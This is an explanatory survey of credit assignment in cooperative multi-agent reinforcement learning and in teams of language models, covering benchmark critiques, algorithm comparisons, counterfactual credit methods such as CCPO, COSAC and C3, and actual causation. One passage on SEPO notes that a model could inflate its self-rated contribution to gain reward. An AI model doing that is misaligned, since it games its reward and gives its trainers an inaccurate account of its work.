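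### Winning without looking

SMAC has a serious flaw in that every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same area, and little that happens afterwards is random. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained "blind" agents that knew only the time step and their own identity number, so they could learn a fixed sequence of actions but could not react to anything. On several maps, including 2s3z, 1c3s5z and 3s5z, they did as well as agents that could see the battle. At least one blind team learned a good policy on all but four maps.

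Ellis and colleagues also predicted the team values of trained QMIX networks from the time step alone. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5% to 10% of the average value.

Finding a good fixed sequence of actions still requires some credit assignment, because agents must learn which actions helped. But the learned values only need to be accurate for one course of events. A method that wins on 3s5z, where Shapley counterfactual credits did especially well, may be unable to assign credit accurately in battles that develop differently each time.

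The revised benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle and varies sight and attack ranges by unit type. Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks with two to ten agents. Six of the tasks were small matrix games. The table covers five of the other 19. It shows each algorithm's average return over five runs, measured at the algorithm's best point in training. Higher returns are better.

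| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | COMA | Central-V | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −18.4 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −30.4 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Predators and prey | 22.2 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| StarCraft (MMM2) | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

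COMA scored lower than central-V on all 19 tasks. In the original StarCraft experiment, COMA had won more often than central-V on all four maps. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's advantage estimates had very high variance.

COMA was competitive only on 3s5z, the map used to tune every algorithm for StarCraft. But it did badly even on the foraging and warehouse tasks used for tuning, so poor tuning on other tasks can't fully explain its results.

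This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, because COMA's critic has to predict the value of every action, while Central-V's only has to predict the value of a state. COMA may have failed because its critic was inaccurate, as in the wildfire study, rather than because comparing an agent's actions is a bad idea.

VDN differs from independent Q-learning mainly in adding up the agents' values, so comparing the two gives a cleaner test of whether this helps. VDN had the higher average return on ten of the 19 tasks and the lower one on seven, and they tied on two. Many of the differences were small, and the clearest gains came on three of the five StarCraft maps. Overall, adding up the values helped on some tasks but not consistently.

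### MAPPO

The best algorithm in the warehouse doesn't divide credit at all. Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) extends PPO, a policy gradient method that uses each batch of data for several updates and limits how far they can change the policy. If $\rho_i$ is the new probability of agent $i$'s action divided by its probability when the agent took it, MAPPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)\right]$$

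The clip function keeps the ratio within the limits that $\epsilon$ sets. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, raising that probability above 0.6 brings no further gain.

MAPPO calculates the advantage by comparing the observed rewards and later predictions with a central critic's estimate of $V$. The critic doesn't receive the agents' actions, so it can't estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. If the critic's input is the same for every agent, they all receive the same advantage. In the additive game, when both agents work half the time, agent 2 still receives +1 for idling while agent 1 works.

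In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) got the best results by adding information about each agent, such as its identity and available actions, to the critic's input. The agents' advantages can then differ, but only because the critic predicts different values for them. The method doesn't compare an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken.

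MAPPO's median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on all 23 SMAC maps tested. In a football task with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. MAPPO also led QMIX by a wide margin in five other football scenarios.

They also tested the methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.9 points and VDN 23.8. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.0, VDN 21.3, and independent PPO (IPPO), whose critic receives only the agent's own observations, 20.8. A central critic therefore helped in the larger Hanabi teams, even without separate credit for each agent.

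### How much depends on tuning

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that QMIX's results depend heavily on settings unrelated to how it divides credit. They changed the optimiser, gave the agents more time to explore and used larger networks, among other things.

The table gives median percentage win rates on five difficult SMAC maps. The first three columns come from Yu and colleagues, who searched the same number of settings for QMIX and MAPPO. The last two come from Hu, Harding and colleagues, who tuned QMIX separately for each map.

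| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX, same search as MAPPO | QMIX, before tuning | QMIX, tuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100 | 98 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88 | 84 | 9 | 0 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 70 | 39 | 56 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84 | 83 | 83 | 3 | 93 |
| MMM2 | 91 | 87 | 88 | 98 | 100 |

On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO seems far better than QMIX in the first comparison, but tuned QMIX does slightly better than MAPPO. The last column makes performance look better than it is because it gives the best result for each map. Even so, the choice of settings can matter more than the choice between QMIX and MAPPO.

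MAPPO is sensitive to its settings too. When Yu and colleagues split each training batch into four parts, MAPPO failed on every map they selected for that test. Using the whole batch gave the best result on 22 of the 23 maps.

Hu, Harding and colleagues then retested several methods after tuning each in the same way. On their difficult tasks, QMIX averaged 94.9%, compared with 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 90.5% for weighted QMIX. Most of the gap between QMIX and VDN came from the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX won 75% of battles and VDN 43%. On the other eight maps, their average win rates were 96.8% and 96.4%. The more flexible methods may still be necessary in games with penalties for acting alone, but these tests were poorly suited to showing this.

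### Why an undivided reward may be enough

Shared weights, small teams and frequent rewards could all make these benchmarks unusually easy, so MAPPO's success on them doesn't show that credit assignment is unnecessary in general.

#### Shared weights

Suppose two agents in the additive game use one policy without role labels, and each works half the time. If agent 1 works alone, both receive an advantage of +1. Agent 1's action then makes working more likely and agent 2's makes idling more likely, but these updates cancel out because they apply to the same policy. If both agents work, the advantage of +5 twice pushes the policy towards working. If both idle, the advantage of −5 twice pushes it away from idling, so no single play now moves the policy in the wrong direction.

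Benchmark agents usually receive an identity number, which lets them behave differently and weakens this effect. With shared weights, an idle agent can still learn from a teammate that works. Papoudakis and colleagues found higher average returns with shared weights in every group of tasks except the matrix games, although the averages do not seem to differ significantly. The benefit was greatest in tasks with sparse rewards. Mahjoub and colleagues, using a measure called *Agent Importance*, found that agents contributed more equally when they shared weights.

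Almost all the agents in Yu and colleagues' tests had the same kinds of observations and actions, so they could share weights. The exception was a two-agent task in which a speaker tells a listener where to go. MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX there without shared weights, but a test with only two agents can't show whether this would hold for larger mixed teams.

#### Team size

In the earlier example where each agent adds +1 or −1 at random, an agent in a team of 27 needs about 104 plays to detect its own effect. Yu and colleagues trained agents for up to 10 million steps on SMAC, which may have been long enough for them to learn despite the noise from 26 teammates. MAPPO won 94% of battles on the 27-agent map.

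SMACv2 gives some support to value decomposition in larger teams. Ellis and colleagues tested teams of five, ten and 20 agents, with three runs per algorithm. QMIX clearly beat MAPPO on one ten-agent map and one 20-agent map, but their final win rates were similar elsewhere. MAPPO was also still improving on several of the larger maps when training ended. QPLEX is more flexible than QMIX but did worse on a number of maps, especially those with 20 agents on each side. Win rates did not generally fall as both armies grew, so these maps do not show that credit assignment becomes a bottleneck at 20 agents.

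Difference rewards significantly outperformed the plain team reward in the beach experiment with 100 agents, which is the clearest evidence that team size matters. By comparison, the largest team in SMACv2 has 20 agents.

IPPO performed almost exactly as well as MAPPO on SMACv2, so Ellis and colleagues suggest that the central critic added little. They also created a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. Both MAPPO and QMIX did poorly on it, so part of the difficulty lies in sharing information, which better credit assignment would not solve.

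#### Frequent rewards

In most SMAC experiments, agents receive rewards throughout a battle. In the warehouse tests, where rewards are rare, COMA, VDN and QMIX learned almost nothing, while MAPPO, IPPO and central-V all learned to make deliveries. These results are evidence against the idea that separate credit is more useful when rewards are rare.

Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards, because an agent's value is hard to learn when it is almost always zero.

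The comparison was somewhat uneven. In the warehouse, MAPPO, IPPO, central-V and COMA trained for 40 million steps, while VDN and QMIX trained for 4 million because they can reuse old data. More training might have helped VDN and QMIX, but COMA failed even though it trained for as many steps as MAPPO.

### Hidden gifts

Credit assignment can also fail in a team of two. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed two agents on a grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door. If both agents open their doors, each also receives a collective reward equal to the sum of the two individual rewards.

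An agent that has used the key must drop it for its teammate. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its teammate has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a "hidden gift". They named the task Manitokan after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

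Keeping the key isn't strictly free-riding, because there is no penalty for dropping it after use. Unlike the three small games, the task gives agents individual rewards as well as a shared one.

#### Which agents learned to share the key

Malenfant and Richards tested VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, COMA, MAPPO, IPPO and independent policy gradient agents, along with MAVEN, which is designed to explore more, and SAF, which lets agents communicate. All the agents had some memory of earlier steps. They ran each algorithm ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task.

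In the basic version, every algorithm earned the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA dropped the key less often than random agents and became bad at opening their own doors. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF still opened their own doors but did not learn to share the key reliably.

Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem. Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent its own previous action as an input, so that it could remember dropping the key. With this input, the independent policy gradient agents earned the collective reward much more often than random agents, although their success varied widely. The other algorithms still failed.

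#### Why the others failed

Malenfant and Richards believe that noise hurt the methods with shared value updates. An agent gets no reward for dropping the key before using it, and dropping it afterwards is rewarded only if the teammate has learned to find the key and open its door. Early in training, most drops therefore go unrewarded. The value of a drop also changes as the teammate learns.

The paper does not establish why MAPPO and IPPO failed even when agents could remember their own actions. It suggests that PPO's clipping may need an extra correction when a teammate's behaviour keeps changing.

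The COMA result needs particular caution because the paper lists 27 inputs for COMA's critic, the same number as for an agent's policy. If that number is correct, the critic received only one agent's observation and not its teammate's action, so it could not calculate COMA's usual counterfactual. A critic with access to both agents' positions and actions might have linked the dropped key to the later reward.

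#### The proposed correction

Malenfant and Richards add a term to the policy gradient to account for the teammate's learning. If $J_c$ is the expected collective reward, agent $j$ follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\psi_j} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j)\, Q(o_j, a_j) + \kappa_j\, \nabla_{\psi_j} \nabla_{\psi_i} J_c\right], \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j)\right]}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second term depends on how a change in one agent's policy alters the effect of a change in the other's. In $\kappa_j$, the policy is the part that concerns the collective reward. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses only each agent's own policy and parameters, so agents don't need access to each other's. Both versions require the designer to separate the collective reward from the individual ones.

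The derivation is doubtful because one step moves the gradient from the logarithm of the policy to the reward, which isn't generally valid in calculus. The factor $\kappa_j$ also grows in magnitude without limit as the policy becomes more certain. It is −1.4 with two equally likely actions, but −18 with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

The evidence for the correction therefore comes from experiments. With longer training and access to their previous actions, policy gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the correction, but their success varied least with it. LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent anticipates how its teammate will learn, reached a similar median success rate but was less stable. Malenfant and Richards tested the correction only on this task with two agents, so it may not work as well in larger teams.

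### Newer comparisons

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compared well-known algorithms on a wider range of fully cooperative tasks, including some where agents observe images. Many algorithms with state-of-the-art results on SMAC and football may do worse than standard baselines on these tasks. A high rank on the popular benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

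As of 2026, no method of dividing credit has consistently outperformed MAPPO in these comparisons. QMIX remains competitive when well tuned, while COMA has done poorly in most independent tests.

Moghaddasi's 2026 wildfire study is unusual because it measured both how accurate the credits were and how well the teams performed. Difference rewards calculated by replay improved on the shared reward, while the COMA-style credits, which were inaccurate, did not. The study used only one simulator with eight agents, but it suggests that crediting each agent separately can help when the estimates are accurate, and that learned critics often fail to provide accurate estimates.

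## Credit in teams of language models

Language models in a team often work in sequence, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. One model writes a plan, the next carries it out, and a third may check the result. The team receives a reward only for the final answer.

Because the models take turns, an early message affects the reward partly through the replies it prompts, but COMA's credit leaves out this effect. COMA's usual baseline also needs a list of the possible actions, and here an action is a whole message, so there are too many to list. A training program can instead sample a few more messages from the model and average over those.

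A team of language models that communicates in text can leave a record of what each model read. A program can go back to any point in that record, replace one message and let the team continue from there. This is an advantage over working with physical robots, since a robot that drops a crate can't return to the moment before.

### One score for every message

The usual baseline in this research is MAGRPO, which Shuo Liu, Christopher Amato and colleagues introduced in 2025. As in GRPO, the team makes several attempts at each question, and every message in an attempt receives that attempt's reward minus the average reward across all attempts at that question.

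If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every message in a correct attempt scores +0.75 and every message in a wrong one scores −0.25. A good plan therefore also scores −0.25 if the solver's mistake makes the attempt fail.

Like the plain team reward, this score pushes each model in the right direction on average but contains noise from teammates. According to *COSAC*, the variance of the score grows in proportion to the number of agents.

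### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* presents CCPO, which compares the team's result with the result it gets without one of its members. The test team consists of a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the final answer. Training has four steps:

1. The Solver reads the Thinker's reasoning and answers, and an automatic checker scores the answer.
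2. The Solver answers the same question again without the Thinker's reasoning.
3. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score.
4. The Solver's credit combines the two scores, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to check.

If the Solver is right both with and without the Thinker's reasoning, the Thinker receives 0 credit. If the Solver is right on its own but wrong with the reasoning, the Thinker receives negative credit.

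The paper argues that this discourages free-riding, but the solo score is a baseline, so subtracting it leaves the Thinker's average gradient unchanged. Suppose the Solver succeeds 80% of the time after a full explanation and 60% of the time after a blank message or no message. The Thinker's shared reward averages 0.8 for the explanation and 0.6 for the blank message, while its CCPO reward averages 0.2 and 0. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, so the average push towards explaining is the same.

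CCPO can therefore help mainly by reducing noise, and it may not do even that when used with GRPO. GRPO already subtracts the group's average, which would cancel the average solo score and leave only that score's random variation. However, CCPO reshapes the credits before GRPO subtracts the average, so the effect may differ.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after GRPO training, with the shared reward first and CCPO second.

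| Model | MATH500 | MinervaMath | Gaokao2023 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0, 61.0 | 13.6, 14.7 | 43.9, 41.6 | 20.0, 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8, 53.4 | 16.5, 20.2 | 38.7, 39.5 | 25.0, 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4, 77.6 | 24.6, 26.1 | 57.7, 59.7 | 57.5, 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0, 79.4 | 26.8, 27.9 | 58.7, 57.4 | 42.5, 52.5 |

CCPO did better with all four models on MATH500 and MinervaMath, but the MATH500 gains amount to only 5 to 11 problems out of 500. The swings on AMC23 were large, but that set has only 40 problems, so 12.5 points is five problems. On AIME25, a harder competition set, both models with reported scores did worse with CCPO.

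Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers. The MATH500 gain disappeared in a test with another optimiser, GSPO, where a pair of OLMo 3 7B models scored 87.0% with the shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO.

The trained Solvers did use the Thinker's reasoning. Removing it lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three pairs tested.

#### Asking the models themselves

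The companion method, SEPO, has each model rate its own and its partner's contributions on a fixed scale after a checker scores the final answer +1 or −1. SEPO combines the two ratings each model receives, converts the results into shares of the total, and compares each share with that model's average share over the group of attempts. It adds 0.2 times the difference to the model's reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

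A model with a share of 0.7, compared with its usual 0.5, therefore receives 1.04 for a right answer and −1.04 for a wrong one. The adjustment is too small to make a wrong answer advantageous. But if training also reinforces the ratings, a model can increase its reward by exaggerating its contribution on questions that the team usually gets right.

SEPO's results were mixed too. Under GSPO, it matched the shared reward on MATH500 with OLMo 3 7B and beat it by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On AMC23, it gained one problem with the larger model and lost three with the smaller one. A team that combined the two models gained four problems on AMC23 but lost 2.6 points on MinervaMath.

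SHARP, the Shapley-based method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, also assigns marginal credit by removing workers. Like any difference reward, it therefore gives no marginal credit to workers that could replace each other.

### Fitting credits from one batch

CCPO needs additional answers and an additional check for each one. *COSAC* instead tries to get more information out of the rewards the team has already received:

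1. The team completes a batch of runs, each with one reward.
2. A regression assigns a value to each possible action of each agent, so that the values of the actions in a run add up to its reward as closely as possible.
3. For each action in a run, the later agents produce several imaginary continuations. The algorithm scores these with the fitted values instead of the real checker.
4. The agent's credit is the predicted reward after its actual action, minus the predicted reward when the agent chooses again and the later agents respond to the new choice.
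5. The agents update in the order in which they act. When an agent's turn comes, all the later agents still behave as they did in the batch, so their responses need no correction.

Suppose the agents in the additive game take turns. Agent 1 works half the time, and agent 2 works 90% of the time after seeing agent 1 work and 50% of the time after seeing it idle. If agent 1 works, the team can expect $6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 9.6$. If it idles, the team can expect $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The average is 5.8, so agent 1's credit for working is $9.6 - 5.8 = 3.8$. Of this, 3 comes from its own work and 0.8 from its influence on agent 2.

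In the other two games, the sum, like VDN, can't distinguish an essential agent from a redundant one when the data is uniform.

COSAC can also fit a value for each pair of actions. In one test, two agents each choose one of four numbered actions, and the team earns 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. With separate values only, COSAC's regret, the reward the team misses while learning, was 0.144, worse than MAGRPO's 0.104. Adding values for pairs reduced it to 0.084 without more reward calls. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Four agents with five kinds of message need 20 separate values and 150 values for pairs.

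Free-form messages are rarely identical, so COSAC groups similar ones and gives each group a value. A correct program and a nearly identical one with a fatal bug could fall into the same group and receive the same credit.

#### Tests on small models

In one experiment, four models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, answered science questions in turn, and the team trained separately on each of ten questions. When the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with MAGRPO. When each correct model added to the reward, MAGRPO reached a slightly higher final reward than COSAC. The experiment measures how fast a team improves on the question it trains on, but doesn't test whether it gets better at others.

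In the other experiment, four 1.7-billion-parameter models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short Python programs. COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MAGRPO's, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, the reduction in regret was 24%. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 comparisons, so COSAC's benefit was mostly faster learning.

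### Running the alternative

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace the imaginary continuations with real ones. Their method is called C3, for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation:

1. The team completes a run, and the program saves the record up to each message.
2. The program returns to one of these points and has the same model write $n$ alternative messages.
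3. For each alternative $j$, the later models finish the run $c$ times. The average reward is $\hat{Q}_j$.
4. The alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

Suppose a model called the Reasoner writes two plans, and another called the Actor writes four answers using each plan. If three answers are right under plan A and one is right under plan B, plan A receives a credit of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and plan B receives −0.5.

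C3 also uses the same eight answers to compute the Actor's credits, subtracting from each answer's score the average score of the other three under the same plan. The one right answer under plan B receives $1 - 0 = 1$, since all the others failed. Each right answer under plan A receives $1 - 2/3 = 0.33$, since two of the other three were also right. MAGRPO would give all four right answers the same score.

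C3's credits are provably correct on average. When the record is restored, $\hat{Q}_j$ equals the true value of alternative $j$ on average. The other alternatives come from the same model in the same context, so their average reward, the baseline, estimates what that model usually achieves there. Subtracting the baseline from $\hat{Q}_j$ therefore estimates the advantage. Including alternative $j$ in its own baseline would shrink the credit.

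#### When the record is enough

All this depends on the record containing everything that affects what happens next. If $\tau$ is the record before the message, $S$ is the complete state of the system, and $Y$ stands for the later messages, the condition is

$$P(Y, R \mid \operatorname{do}(a), \tau) = P(Y, R \mid \operatorname{do}(a), S)$$

Here $\operatorname{do}(a)$ means that the program inserts message $a$. Restarting from the record must give the same probabilities for all later messages and rewards as restarting from the true state.

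The condition holds for a team whose models read only the question, earlier messages and fixed instructions. If the models use tools or a memory, the program must save and restore what these contain. The program may also redraw random outcomes, such as a simulated dice roll, from the same probabilities, which adds noise but no bias.

C3's guarantee may not apply when agents use a live website, because restoring the text doesn't return the site to its earlier state. The site's contents may change between the original run and the continuation, or an agent may already have bought the last ticket.

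Chen and colleagues call the credit "exact" when the condition holds, meaning that the only remaining error is random variation between continuations, which can still be large.

### Why removing an agent shifts the credits

C3 compares a message with other messages the same model might have written, whereas CCPO compares it with no message at all. Let $V$ be the average reward with the agent present and $V_\varnothing$ the average without its message. For a message with value $Q(a)$, removal gives

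$$Q(a) - V_\varnothing = \left(Q(a) - V\right) + \left(V - V_\varnothing\right)$$

The first bracket is the advantage, and the second is an offset that is the same for every message. If three equally likely plans succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, their advantages are +20, 0 and −20 points. If the team succeeds half the time without a plan, measuring credit by removing the plan gives +30, +10 and −10 points.

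More runs give a more precise estimate of the difference between $V$ and $V_\varnothing$, but they don't shrink the offset, because both are fixed averages. Chen and colleagues also show that removing an agent can give later models inputs far from their usual ones. If the next model reads the agent's message word for word and the agent leaves it blank with probability $p$, the total variation distance between the model's inputs with and without the agent is at least $1-p$. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Since agents rarely write blank messages, it is usually close to 1.

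The effect on the reward may be much smaller, because it also depends on how strongly the reward responds to the changed input. Chen and colleagues tested three agents on 150 maths questions and measured the offset from removing the first agent. Among the 52 questions where that agent had a strong influence and its messages differed in value, the offset averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the offsets ranged from −0.08 to +0.19.

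The offset leaves the order of the messages unchanged and, like any baseline, doesn't affect the average gradient. It does affect comparisons of credit between agents or between points in a run. It is also useful on its own because it shows whether the team does better with the agent than without it.

### How accurate the credits are

To check C3, Chen and colleagues had the Reasoner write four plans for each question and compared C3's ranking of the plans with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations per plan. With four continuations per plan, C3's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A ranking based on a second set of 16 continuations reached 0.73, so C3 was close to the best agreement possible with this reference.

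A critic trained on the same kind of data from 400 questions reached only 0.29, and it did not improve much with up to four times as much data. However, the critic was a small text encoder, so a larger one might do better. A trained critic also needs no continuations.

These results come from a team of two, where C3 works best. To measure reliability in longer teams, Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four continuations into two pairs and checked how well the two resulting rankings agreed. The table gives this reliability for the first message in each team. The signal is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and the noise is the variance of a four-continuation average.

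| Team | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Three agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Four agents, two in parallel | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

For a given variance $\sigma^2$ between continuations, the noise in a C3 credit is

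$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)}$$

This doesn't depend on the number of agents. Reliability falls mainly because the first message matters less in larger teams. In the team of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so one version is about as good as another. Two separate rankings of its messages would each need about 65 continuations per message, instead of two, to have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

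Later messages in a long team may be easier to judge, but the table doesn't cover them.

### Results in training

Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner and Actor on maths problems, using the same four-billion-parameter model for both roles. With messages limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. C3's gain over MAGRPO averaged 8.28 points across five training runs per method, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. On the other three benchmarks, the differences were not statistically significant.

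Most of the MATH500 gain disappeared when the message limit was 2,048 tokens instead of 512. C3 then scored 89.5%, MAPPO 88.9% and the untrained model 88.5%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training failed and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. This comparison used only one trained model per method. The untrained model with the longer limit did better than any trained team with the shorter one, so much of the earlier gain may have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

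C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the 2,048-token test. For each question, C3 generates two plans and eight answers, a total of ten messages, whereas eight separate runs need 16. In a team of three with the shorter limit, C3 again led on MATH500 and used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

*COSAC*, a paper from a competing group, reports the opposite result. In its science-question experiment, C3 learned more slowly than every other method. With the reward for agreement, C3 averaged 0.56 during training, compared with 0.66 for MAGRPO. The experiment gave each method a similar number of reward calls. C3 used its ten calls per update on two complete runs and eight continuations, while the others used theirs on eight complete runs.

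Differences in how the continuations were arranged probably explain part of the disagreement. In the two-agent test, every answer was used both to judge a plan and to train the Actor, which doesn't happen when C3 runs separate continuations for each message. With four alternatives at every point and four separate continuations for each, a team of ten would write 760 messages to judge a single ten-message run. C3 is therefore best suited to small teams and checks that use few resources, while COSAC has an advantage when each check uses a lot. Each group tested its own method against a rival's, and no model in these studies had more than eight billion parameters.

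### Reusing the same luck

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces TWICE, a method that reduces the noise in continuations without running more of them. TWICE trains single agents that search for information and answer questions.

A language model can choose each token by adding random numbers to the scores of the possible tokens and taking the highest total. TWICE saves these numbers from the original run and reuses them for the later turns when it replaces a decision. If the new decision makes little difference, the two runs tend to continue identically and earn the same reward. With new random numbers, one run might succeed and the other fail by chance.

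The credit is still correct on average, because each run on its own follows the model's usual probabilities. Its variance is $1-\rho$ times what it would be with independent continuations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With $\rho = 0.8$, for example, the variance is a fifth as large.

Surio and colleagues report that the share of credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7% across seven question-answering benchmarks with TWICE and 40.3% with a method that used independent continuations and the same number of tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 46.5% and 44.3%, respectively.

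This could help in longer chains of agents, where small differences between messages are hard to detect. But the search tool in these tests always returned the same results for the same query, and each run had only one agent. In a team, changing a message may lead later agents to write quite different replies even with the same random numbers, which would reduce the benefit.

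## Finding which agent caused an outcome

A learning algorithm uses an agent's credit to adjust that agent, but after an accident or a success, people often want to know which agent caused it. The table compares the credits from earlier sections for one outcome, in which both agents work and the team earns 10. Its last row gives the degree of responsibility, a measure from research on causation that ranges from 0 to 1. The COMA and VDN rows assume that each agent works half the time.

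| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 6 and 4 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| COMA | 3 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| VDN (gap between working and idling) | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Shapley value | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the additive game, all four credit measures give agent 1 one and a half times as much credit as agent 2. COMA's figures are lower only because it compares each agent's action with the average result under that agent's own policy. When contributions add up, any of the four is a reasonable measure of what each agent contributed.

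In the game where both agents must work to earn the reward of 10, the difference reward credits each agent with the full 10, and the other three methods credit each with 5. The Shapley value gives 5 because it splits the reward between the agents, while COMA's 5 depends on how often the agents usually work.

The one-suffices game is the hardest to interpret. Difference rewards and COMA give both agents 0. If credit showed who caused the outcome, this would mean that nobody switched off the alarm. VDN and the Shapley value give each agent 5, the same as when both agents are needed.

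### The but-for test

Under a common legal test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for that action. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

Difference rewards apply almost the same test. In a one-step task, an agent's difference reward is nonzero exactly when the team reward would have changed if the agent had taken the default action. Each agent is therefore a but-for cause of the team reward of 10 in the additive and both-needed games, but neither agent is a but-for cause of it in the one-suffices game.

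Halpern and Pearl illustrate the problem with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. The house would have burned without fire A, so fire A fails the test, although most people would call it the cause.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies the but-for test to groups of actions as well as single ones. A group is a but-for cause if changing all its actions could have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them could not. In the one-suffices game, the two robots' actions pass the test as a pair. This explains why the alarm stopped, but it doesn't divide the responsibility between the robots.

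The pattern is reversed for failures. If both agents idle in the game where one agent's effort is enough, either could have prevented the failure alone, so each agent's idling is a but-for cause. If both idle in the game that needs both agents, neither could have prevented the failure alone, so neither agent's idling is a but-for cause.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl test each action under altered circumstances. In their definition, an action is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

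1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the action under some change of circumstances. It must still occur if the agent acts as it did, and it must not occur if the agent acts differently.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, such as a beep that the robot made while pressing the switch.

In the one-suffices game, we change the circumstances by letting agent 2 idle. The alarm then stops if and only if agent 1 works, so agent 1's work is an actual cause, and by the same argument so is agent 2's. Halpern and Pearl discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. In one version either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other both are needed. Each arsonist is a cause in both versions, so redundant agents count as causes under the definition, but it doesn't distinguish them from essential ones.

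The second condition has a further requirement for cases where one action produces the outcome before another can. The outcome must still occur after the agent's real action even if events between the action and the outcome stay as they actually were. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw could matter only if Suzy had not thrown. But his rock never hit the bottle, and if that stays fixed, the bottle survives in that case even though he throws, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

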